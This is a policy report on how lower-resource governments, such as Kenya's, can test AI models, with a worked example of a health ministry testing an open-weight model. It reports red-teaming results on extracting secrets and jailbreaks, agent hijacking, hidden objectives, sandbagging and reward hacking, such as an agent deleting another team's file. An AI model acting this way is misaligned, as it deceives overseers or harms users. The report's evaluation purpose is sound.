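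Kenya and Canada may also have chosen to specialise. Marking Kiswahili requires fluent speakers, whom Kenya can supply more easily than Singapore, and using one platform for every language makes the results easier to compare. It would also be wasteful for ten institutes to buy the same chips and run the same prompts. But specialising is safer for a country that could run its own tests if the arrangement ended. Without that capacity, Kenya would need outside help to find out whether a new version of a model was less safe than the last.

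Public tools can supply part of that reserve. Singapore published the multilingual prompts and Moonshot's software, and anyone can download the two models. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, is small enough to run on one high-end chip. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the exercise, but Kenya hardly needs one for material that is already public. It would still need engineers, a rented chip and people to mark the answers. The agent exercise is harder to repeat because the report does not name the models, and one of them has closed weights.

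The claim about the judges is weaker. Adan and colleagues observe that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of participants with little control over the tests, but they do not say that one caused the other. India, for instance, was not a member, so no Indian institute took part in the Hindi or Telugu tests. In the multilingual exercise, however, the judge did worst in Japanese, even though the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Japan among the leaders of that exercise too. Kiswahili was not among the six worst languages. A judge's weakness in a language probably depends more on its training and the type of task than on who leads the exercise.

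These objections weaken the general theory more than the practical advice. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should lead the testing of at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also want written terms that last several years, separate checks of the judge in each language, and the right to publish and reuse the tests. A government can request these terms without accepting the theory. For Kenya, controlling the scoring of its fraud tasks would have been a modest next step that required no new hardware.

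### Guidance instead of joint tests

The network completed three joint tests in its first nine months and has since concentrated on agreeing on good practice. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint test published after the agent exercise of July 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists points on which members agree, including that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. Members published their first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), to coincide with a meeting in Seoul in July. It covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and finding faults in a test.

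Written guidance is cheap to share and reaches countries outside the network, whereas only members could take part in the joint tests. But it doesn't give Kenya's institute models to test or data to analyse. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next work on best practice for agents and doesn't mention another joint test.

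The same page summarises the French institute's advice to evaluators with little time, money or computing power. They should first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only where these reveal a possible problem. For example, a health ministry could have nurses ask a chatbot a few dozen questions in Kiswahili before paying anyone to run thousands.

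## Testing an open-weight model before a ministry uses it: a worked example

The health ministry in this example, its pass marks and its test results are invented, but the tools, studies and chip prices are real. The ministry wants an assistant to answer rural nurses' questions about drug doses, referrals and clinic procedures. The assistant has to work in English, Swahili and three invented local languages, Ashani, Besori and Corim. The ministry has picked an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, roughly the size of the larger Sunflower model, because one high-end chip can run it. The ministry's testing team has two engineers, a pharmacist and ten nurses, two per language, who can each spare a few days.

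### Recording the exact version

Developers often release several sizes and updates of a model under one name, and other people publish copies that they have compressed, merged or retrained, so the name alone does not identify the files. The engineers therefore download the weights from the developer's page and calculate a hash for each file, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. They compare the hashes with those the developer published, store a copy of the files offline, and record the date and the licence. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it does not show what the developer put in it.

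The same weights can give different answers under different settings. The record therefore includes the numerical precision of the weights, the software that runs them, and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary at random. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application adds to every question. Recording these settings takes an afternoon, and without them nobody could tell a year later whether a different result came from the model or the set-up.

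### Defining harm with nurses and patients

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers a free procedure that a ministry can follow. Testers first identify the relevant risks and set their own pass marks, as the kit sets no universal one. They then run the tests and assess the results. The kit covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and user instructions that override the application's safeguards.

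A list of five risks is still too general for a nurse to use when marking an answer. Before its first red-teaming challenge in 2024, IMDA asked experts from nine Asian countries for at least ten examples of each kind of bias, in English and their own languages. They then voted on which kinds mattered most in their countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), India put caste first and South Korea included physical appearance. Vietnam included age, because people there tend to respect the old and look down on the young.

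Local experts can also write the test questions. Dias describes how Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society organisation, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities. They adapted templates from the safety tests of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and wrote new ones, producing more than 1,000 prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. The work also showed where the original framework did not fit India, as adapting the bias test for seven Indian languages had done.

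The ministry can hold a similar workshop in a day or two. Each nurse brings ten real questions, without patients' names, and patient groups describe what they fear. The team turns these into definitions with borderline examples. For instance, a tenfold overdose for a child is plainly unsafe, but the markers also need to know how to mark a correct dose that lacks a pregnancy warning.

The team sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because officials who have already announced a launch may find reasons to accept any score. In this example, the ministry will launch the assistant in a language only if it is reasonably confident that no more than 4 per cent of answers are wrong or unsafe. The team counts missed referrals separately from needless ones, because failing to send a sick child to hospital can be fatal, while a needless trip wastes a day.

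### Two thousand questions in five languages

The team expands the nurses' questions into a set of 2,000 and translates it into all five languages, changing names, foods and brands of medicine where necessary. Ready-made benchmarks would save work but would barely test the model on the national treatment guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that companies testing real applications in a Singapore pilot reached a similar conclusion and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public.

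The model answers each question five times, because the same question can get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. If a question and its answer average 800 tokens together, the whole test takes:

2,000 questions × 5 languages × 5 repeats × 800 tokens = 40 million tokens

A chip that handles many questions at once might process 2,000 tokens a second, so the test would take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. In mid-October 2026, an H100, a common high-end chip, rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The test therefore costs between $15 and $20. Models split words from unfamiliar languages into more tokens, which could double or triple the cost, and the engineers will need several trial runs. Even so, the total should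 stay below a few hundred dollars.

Availability may be a bigger problem than price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, every type of chip had sold out for renters without a long contract. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Providers in such a market have little reason to serve a ministry that needs a chip for one day every few months, so the ministry might do better to share one with a university.

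The largest open-weight models need much more hardware. Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so it would need at least ten B300 chips, which hold nearly 290 gigabytes each. The ministry would rent 16, in two servers of eight, to leave room for the conversations. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that a B300 cost $10.85 an hour in late November, so 16 would cost about $174 an hour.

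| | 30-billion-parameter model on one H100 | Model of Kimi K3's size on 16 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $3.53 | $174 |
| One test of 5.6 hours, at the same speed | $20 | $960 |
| Running the service all year | $31,000 | $1.5 million |

The ministry could afford to test the larger model, but probably not to use it every day. Dias suggests testing with four to eight chips for medium and large models and dozens for very large ones, which is more than this example uses. If the model fits in memory, extra chips mainly shorten the test.

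The ministry's test is about a three-hundredth the size of HELM, a broad comparison of language models, because it has to judge only one model for one job. HELM's cost is therefore a misleading guide to what the ministry would spend. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested 30 models in 42 scenarios for HELM. According to Dias, the evaluation used 12.2 billion tokens, cost $38,001 in fees for closed models and took about 19,500 chip-hours for open ones.

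Free software automates most of the routine work. An engineer using Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, supplies the questions, a way of getting answers and a scoring rule, and the program runs the test and logs every exchange. Singapore's Project Moonshot offers ready-made tests from the Starter Kit and grades the application from A to E. In Anthropic's Petri, one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested, and another scores them.

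Free tools can still involve paid services. In an example from AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, Moonshot uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the automated judge, so the tester needs an account and the answers are sent to OpenAI. A ministry whose test questions come from real patients may not be allowed to send them. It can run an open-weight judge on its own chip, but it then has to find out how well that judge reads Besori.

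### Marking the answers

The engineers first test the model as they downloaded it. They need only a rough result at this point, so the nurses mark 100 answers in each language. The full marking waits for the finished application. Two nurses then independently mark 500 randomly chosen answers in each language, to different questions, at about two minutes per answer:

500 answers × 5 languages × 2 people × 2 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours

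Each of the ten nurses works for nearly 17 hours, and the pharmacist settles disagreements. At an assumed $15 an hour, the marking costs $2,500, more than a hundred times the cost of renting the chip. The nurses do not see the automated judge's verdicts, because these might influence them.

The judge scores all 10,000 answers in each language, but it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts. The share it rejects overall is therefore a mixture of correct and false alarms. If *p* is the true share of unacceptable answers, then:

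observed = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Health officials may recognise this formula. It is the classic way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the test and the human-marked sample.

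Suppose the judge rejects 12 per cent of answers in both Besori and Corim, with a specificity of 0.95 in each. In Besori its sensitivity is 0.90, so the true rate of unacceptable answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 82 are unacceptable, and the judge rejects 74 of them. It also wrongly rejects 46 of the 918 good ones, for a total of 120.

In Corim the sensitivity is only 0.50, about what one judge achieved on a set of Japanese answers in the joint tests by government institutes. The true rate is then 0.07 / 0.45, or 15.6 per cent. The same raw score overstates the true rate in Besori and understates it in Corim, so a ministry that relied on it would think the assistant worked equally well in both.

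The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 500 marked answers per language, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 11 per cent for Besori and 9 to 22 per cent for Corim. The nurses' marks alone give narrower intervals, about 6 to 11 per cent and 13 to 19 per cent. So at this sample size the judge adds nothing to the estimate of the overall failure rate. It is more useful for comparing topics and for finding suspicious answers among the thousands that nobody has read.

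PPI++ is another formula for combining the two sources, and it limits the error that a bad judge can introduce. It starts from the human marks, then adjusts the estimate according to whether the judge rejected a larger share of answers in the whole test than in the marked sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker. In the simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ was more reliable than the standard correction.

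Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. In a test of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a combined score (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than chance, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one biology comparison produced the wrong winner with high confidence. The nurses therefore have to mark new answers whenever the model changes, even if the judge and the questions stay the same, so each new version will be expensive to test however cheap chips become.

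### Red-teaming in each language

Testing the assistant with ordinary questions shows how often it fails in normal use. Red-teamers look for failures that those questions would miss, and a ministry could organise this work in different ways by following either of two challenges held in Singapore.

In the first, held in November 2024, IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence invited 54 experts from nine countries, mostly in language and culture, to look for stereotypes in four models. They had to write as ordinary users and could not try to hack the models. In half a day they submitted 2,209 answers, and trained markers accepted 1,335 of them as biased. A single prompt was enough in 86 per cent of these cases, and 69 per cent involved a regional language. Both figures are shares of the accepted answers, so they do not show how often the models failed overall. IMDA also notes that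 the participants' command of each language affected the split between languages.

The markers rejected about 40 per cent of the experts' submissions, which shows how much people disagree about bias. For the second challenge, in January 2026, IMDA chose a task that doesn't require judging bias. It hid secret text in seven simulated applications, and participants scored by making an application reveal it. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, took part. They had three hours, divided equally between English and their own language. The applications ran on two open-weight models, each with 27 billion parameters, about the size of the ministry's model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

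| Class of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting weaker understanding of a language or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual forms of text that safeguards do not recognise | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to politeness, status or authority | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

Three of the four classes of attack worked more often in regional languages, though one only very slightly, and the fourth, appeals to social norms, worked less often. The regional figure is a poor guide to any one language because it averages languages as different as Japanese and Lao, and the countries did not all use the same model. Vietnamese participants found a method that quickly beat the easy applications in their own language but worked much less well on those in other languages, such as Malay.

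Individual cases can be more extreme than the averages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the secret in English, while in Khmer the same application revealed it in reply to one simple question. IMDA also found that the same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time.

Public exercises can recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online pilot open to any adult resident of the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three models give harmful food advice, plan impossible journeys or reveal the endings of films. The 30 highest scorers could then join an exercise at a cybersecurity conference, where they tested office software from four companies.

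Kennedy and colleagues argue that most countries that develop AI could run such exercises, and that small companies would get testing they could not organise themselves. Some of these researchers helped run the exercises, and they do not compare the volunteers with a professional team. Open recruitment also favours people with free time and a good internet connection, which would exclude many rural nurses. Humane Intelligence and UNESCO have published a free playbook for interested ministries, *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, with definitions and step-by-step instructions.

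The ministry can combine both Singapore designs in two days. On the first day, nurses use the assistant as they would at work and flag harmful answers. On the second, computing students and speakers of each language attack it. The engineers plant fake patient records with unique code words beforehand, so a code word in an answer confirms a leak. They repeat each successful attack ten times to see how reliably it works, keep the prompts private, and add them to the tests for later versions.

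### What zero failures means

Suppose the assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions without recommending a dangerous dose. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power 300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. In general, after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

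If 1 per cent of answers were dangerous, a service that handles 3,000 dosing questions a day would give 30 dangerous answers a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need to check 30,000 answers and find none that were dangerous. At two minutes each, this would take one person 1,000 hours. It takes less work to design the assistant so that it never calculates a dose and shows the relevant page of the national guidelines instead.

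The trials also have to be independent. Five answers to each of 60 questions are not 300 independent trials, because a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. The rule does not apply to red-teaming either, because red-teamers choose their prompts to cause failures. Three hundred failed attacks are encouraging, but a more skilful attacker might succeed at the first attempt.

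### Testing the finished application

The engineers next fine-tune the model on the national treatment guidelines and on text in the three local languages. This should improve its answers, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless.

The team therefore repeats the full test and compares the two versions question by question. If fine-tuning corrects 60 answers and spoils 25, the average score goes up, but all 25 new errors might concern doses for newborns. The red team also repeats its successful attacks and some that failed.

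The nurses will use an application built on the model, with a system prompt, filters, a login and a search tool that finds passages in the guidelines. Dias points out that tests of the model alone miss faults in these other parts, and that this matters most in developing countries, where applications often run on open models from elsewhere. For example, a good model can give the wrong dose if the search tool retrieves last year's guidelines.

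The Starter Kit recommends testing the application as a whole first, then testing its parts if the results are disappointing. If the assistant gives a wrong dose, the engineers check whether the search tool found the right page. If it did, they check whether the model read the page correctly. The kit also includes tests for whether an application has become too cautious. A filter that blocks every question about opioids would stop some misuse but also leave a nurse without advice on pain relief.

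### What access to the weights adds

The ministry could run most of these tests through a company's interface, though less privately and with no guarantee that the model stays the same. With the weights, it can also run thousands of attacks without the company blocking its account, and switch off each filter to see how much protection that filter gives.

The engineers can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which can show when it gave the right dose but nearly chose a wrong one. They can fine-tune a copy on a small amount of bad data to see how easily its safeguards fail, which matters if district offices will be allowed to adapt the model themselves.

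With more expertise, auditors can study the model's internal activity. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The comparison does not isolate the value of the weights, because the training data also helped. A ministry would rarely have that data, and its two engineers would probably lack those teams' specialist skills.

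### Deciding and monitoring

The following results, based on the nurses' marks for the finished application, are invented. The judge has the same error rates in every language except Corim, where it misses half of the unacceptable answers.

| Language | Judge's raw failure rate | Failures in 500 marked answers | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 5 (1.0%) | 0.4–2.3% | Launch |
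| Swahili | 6% | 8 (1.6%) | 0.8–3.1% | Launch |
| Ashani | 9% | 25 (5.0%) | 3.4–7.3% | Trial in a few clinics, with a pharmacist checking answers |
| Besori | 12% | 41 (8.2%) | 6.1–10.9% | Search of the guidelines only |
| Corim | 12% | 78 (15.6%) | 12.7–19.0% | Search of the guidelines only |

The ministry launches only in languages where the whole interval lies below the 4 per cent pass mark. The average failure rate across the five languages is 6.3 per cent, which describes none of them well. If the ministry had looked only at the average, it would have either denied nurses a good service in English and Swahili or given Corim speakers a bad one.

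The decision is less fair to nurses who work in the smaller languages, since they get a poorer tool. The ministry can reduce the gap by paying for more training text in Corim, but launching a service that gives one bad answer in six would not help those nurses. The engineers record the version, tests, results and reasons in a short report, and a named official signs it. Whether anyone outside the ministry can enforce the decision depends on national law.

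After the launch, two nurses in each language mark 100 recent answers a month, with patients' details removed. This takes 33 hours a month across all five languages. The sample will reveal a large decline in quality but not a small one. If the failure rate in Swahili rose from 1.6 to 8 per cent, the nurses would expect to find about eight bad answers instead of one or two, but they could easily miss a rise to 3 per cent.

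Nurses also need a button to report a dangerous answer, and somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the assistant off. Any change to the weights, system prompt or treatment guidelines requires another test. The team can limit the work by rerunning the automated part after every change and repeating the full 167 hours of marking only when the model itself changes.

### What a small team cannot establish

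Some dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are too rare or too specialised for this procedure. Counting the model's dangerous answers would not show whether it increases the danger, because the user might have found the same information in a library. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. This requires comparing people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the model, and the model working alone.

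A health ministry with two engineers could not run such a trial. The trial needs enough participants to make it unlikely that a dangerous effect goes unnoticed. It also has to use harmless tasks in place of the real ones, and researchers must then show that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the real ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say these trials can take months, by which time newer models are available.

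The ministry also has less need to test whether the model could help a terrorist, because anyone can download the weights whether or not clinics use the assistant. It can reasonably leave that question to better-equipped institutes and read what they publish. But it remains responsible for any danger it adds, for example by connecting the assistant to patient records or to the system that orders controlled drugs.

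Hidden behaviour is harder to set aside because it could affect the ministry's own patients. Someone could train a model to recommend one company's medicine whenever a question mentions a particular district. If none of the 2,000 questions mentions that district, the model will pass, even if the questions are run fifty times instead of five. The 3/*n* rule does not help because it covers only the kinds of question in the sample. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that models can deliberately do worse in a test to conceal an ability. Access to the weights gives specialists more ways to look for such behaviour, but no method can yet rule it out.

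The ministry can at least test how well its own team finds hidden faults. Researchers have published open-weight models with planted faults for this purpose, much like the test samples sent to laboratories. The engineers could also fine-tune a small model to give the wrong dose of one drug, only in Besori, and ask colleagues who do not know the fault to test it. If the team finds six out of ten such faults, the ministry will know that a clean report on a real model is weak evidence that the model has no hidden faults. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. The engineers should store the faulty copies separately and record their hashes so that nobody installs one in a clinic by mistake.

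## Relying on tests published by other governments

A health ministry with two engineers has to rely on better-equipped institutes abroad to answer some questions about a model, such as whether it helps hackers. Medical regulators have shared work this way for decades. Few lower-resource states can inspect a vaccine factory on another continent, so WHO does it for them.

### WHO's lists of approved products

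Prequalification is WHO's review of whether a vaccine, medicine or diagnostic test is good enough for United Nations agencies to buy. WHO began with vaccines in 1987 and added diagnostic tests in 2010. The manufacturer of a diagnostic test submits data on its design and accuracy. WHO staff review the file, inspectors visit the factory, and an independent laboratory tests the product on samples with known contents. WHO publishes its decision and can remove a product later if inspections or complaints reveal faults.

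Emergency use listing is a faster procedure for products that do not yet have a full licence. WHO assesses the data available so far and lists the product for a limited time while the manufacturer collects more. WHO used an early version of this procedure during the West African Ebola epidemic. It listed the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on 15 February 2021, and Ghana received its first doses nine days later through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. On its own, Ghana's regulator would have needed far longer to review the vaccine and inspect the factory in India that made it.

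National regulators still decide whether to allow the product in their countries, check shipments, and watch for side effects and fakes. To speed up the decision, WHO can give them its full assessment in confidence, and they then aim to decide within 90 days.

A good product can also fail because of local conditions. Most rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein that the deadliest malaria parasite normally produces. In Eritrea many parasites had lost the gene for it, so infected patients got negative results, and the government switched to another kind of test in 2016. A factory inspection could not have revealed the problem, which health workers noticed when they compared the rapid test results with what they saw under a microscope.

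Dependence on a single reviewer can cause delays. The United States licensed a vaccine against mpox in 2019, but WHO prequalified it only on 13 September 2024, a month after declaring an international emergency over the disease. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had approved the vaccine itself that June, but UNICEF and Gavi, which buy most vaccines for the poorest countries, normally wait for WHO to prequalify a vaccine before buying it. High prices and scarce doses also limited access, so WHO's review explains only part of the delay.

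No international body approves AI models in this way. A ministry that wants a second opinion has to look for a published test, often one that another government ran for its own purposes.

### American tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has published several detailed tests of Chinese open-weight models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

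The gap in security was larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which uses hidden instructions like those in the joint agent tests. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details. NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so the two rates could be 1 and 12 per cent, or 8 and 96 per cent.

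In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, five weeks after the model's release. In CAISI's tests, Kimi scored 56.2 per cent on a benchmark of real software faults, behind GPT-5 at 63.0 but well ahead of the open-weight gpt-oss at 42.6. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on one set of high-school mathematics problems. Its political answers in Chinese matched about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

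By May 2026 CAISI was combining its benchmarks into a single scale, using a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

On the published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance, or odds of about 14 to 1. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything from hacking to mathematics.

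CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. The difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI included unpublished tasks, so V4 Pro could not have seen the answers in training. On one, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60. On a public set of software faults, V4 Pro scored 74 and Opus 4.6 scored 79. Unpublished tasks may be harder in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason not to rely on developers' own scores.

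CAISI describes its methods most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from another Chinese company. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented chips. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Small choices still affected the results. Mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

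GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's earlier models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, but it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI tailored to each model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request stated no malicious purpose. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

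### The British and American note on Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model, and covers only hacking. K3 scored 32 per cent on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for about 20 of the flaws.

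The evaluators also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

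The evaluators ran fewer tests than usual because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they published their first results before the planned release of the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The evaluators' note gives no hash, so a ministry cannot confirm that the weights it downloads are the ones they tested.

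A model's score can also change between two tests by the same body. The July report on GLM-5.2 gives the model 21.4 per cent on the browser benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9, but the K3 note gives it 24 per cent. The note does not explain the difference. A gap of two or three points between models in different reports may therefore not reflect a real difference in capability.

### Gray Swan's tracker of model behaviour

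Private companies also publish tests. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benchmark tests each model on 25 such scenarios and repeats each variant five times.

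A ministry would do better to look up the exact model than to judge it by whether its weights are open. The headline of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) includes "Open Models Faring Worst", which the cheating figures only partly support. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent), cheated more than all four. One of Google's newer Gemini 4 models, at 19.5 per cent, also cheated more than the open-weight model with the lowest rate.

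Models also rank differently on different tests. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, although some Google models cheated often. A ministry whose agent reads emails from the public should worry more about hidden instructions, while one whose agent closes case files should worry more about cheating.

### Which results apply in another country

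A model with the same weights and settings should behave the same way in any country, so a weakness found in another government's tests remains a weakness wherever people run the unmodified model. Good results are less certain to carry over, because a ministry's languages, users and tools may expose faults that the original testers did not look for.

| Published result | How far it applies elsewhere | What the state still has to check |
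|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Fully, even if the government never uses the model | How well its own networks are protected |
| Hijacking or cheating by agents | Mostly, for the same weights | Its own tools and filters, and attacks in local languages |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Only while the safeguards remain in place | Whether users can alter the model |
| Political slant | Only in the languages tested | Questions about its own politics |
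| Cost | Hardly at all if the state runs the model itself | Local prices for chips, power and staff |
| Quality of answers in English | Partly | Local languages, and local facts such as drug brands |
| Any score for the original weights | Uncertain after fine-tuning or compression | The exact version in use |
| Compliance with the tester's laws | Not at all | Its own laws on privacy, health and public services |

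Hacking test results are the easiest for other governments to use. Criminals can use Kimi K3 too, so the national team that handles cyber attacks can act on the British and American note immediately and start by securing weakly protected government networks, without repeating the test.

Results on safeguards need more care. For its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the filters that American companies put around their closed models but added none to the Chinese ones. This fairly represents what customers get by default, but a ministry can add filters to a downloaded model, and the published figures do not show how much they would help. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with those filters off. Ordinary customers cannot get those versions, so a closed American model's hacking score may be for a version that no ministry could buy.

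Language limits the usefulness of almost all published test results. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking include MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. But CAISI published only an overall score of 83.2 per cent, and a model could do very badly in Yoruba without lowering that average much. Publishing the score for each language would take CAISI almost no extra work and would help African governments more than a more precise English score.

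The biggest gap is in which models governments test. CAISI tests the strongest Chinese models, which most lower-resource states cannot afford to run every day. None of the five evaluations described above covered the small Qwen 3 models on which Uganda's Sunflower is built. A health ministry may find no government's opinion on the small model it plans to use, whereas a regulator can usually find WHO's opinion on a common malaria test.

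### When a government tests a rival's products

American companies compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the American government openly wants them to win. When NIST released the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though American models such as GPT-5 are also foreign to a ministry in Lusaka.

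*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and that it left out other open models. The last objection is partly wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, though it omitted well-known ones such as Llama and Mistral. The objection about bias is stronger, because a government can report every number honestly and still serve its own interests in its choice of questions. CAISI counted Chinese state narratives because the Action Plan told it to look for foreign influence. It had no such reason to test whether American models slant their accounts of American foreign policy, which a government in Africa or Latin America might well want to know.

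There is little sign that CAISI's numbers are distorted. In 2025 it found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. But in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking and that Kimi seldom repeated party talking points in English. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, which would stop it from picking the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

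British involvement makes the note on K3 somewhat more credible. The UK has less reason to want Chinese open-weight models to fail, since its own small companies use them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow if the United States tightens its restrictions, and that the UK institute's technical credibility is a better basis for governing such models than competition. But Britain is a close American ally, and the two institutes worked together, so their agreement does not count as two independent tests. Similar results from a Chinese institute would be much more convincing, because it would have no motive to exaggerate a Chinese model's faults.

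### What it takes to repeat a test

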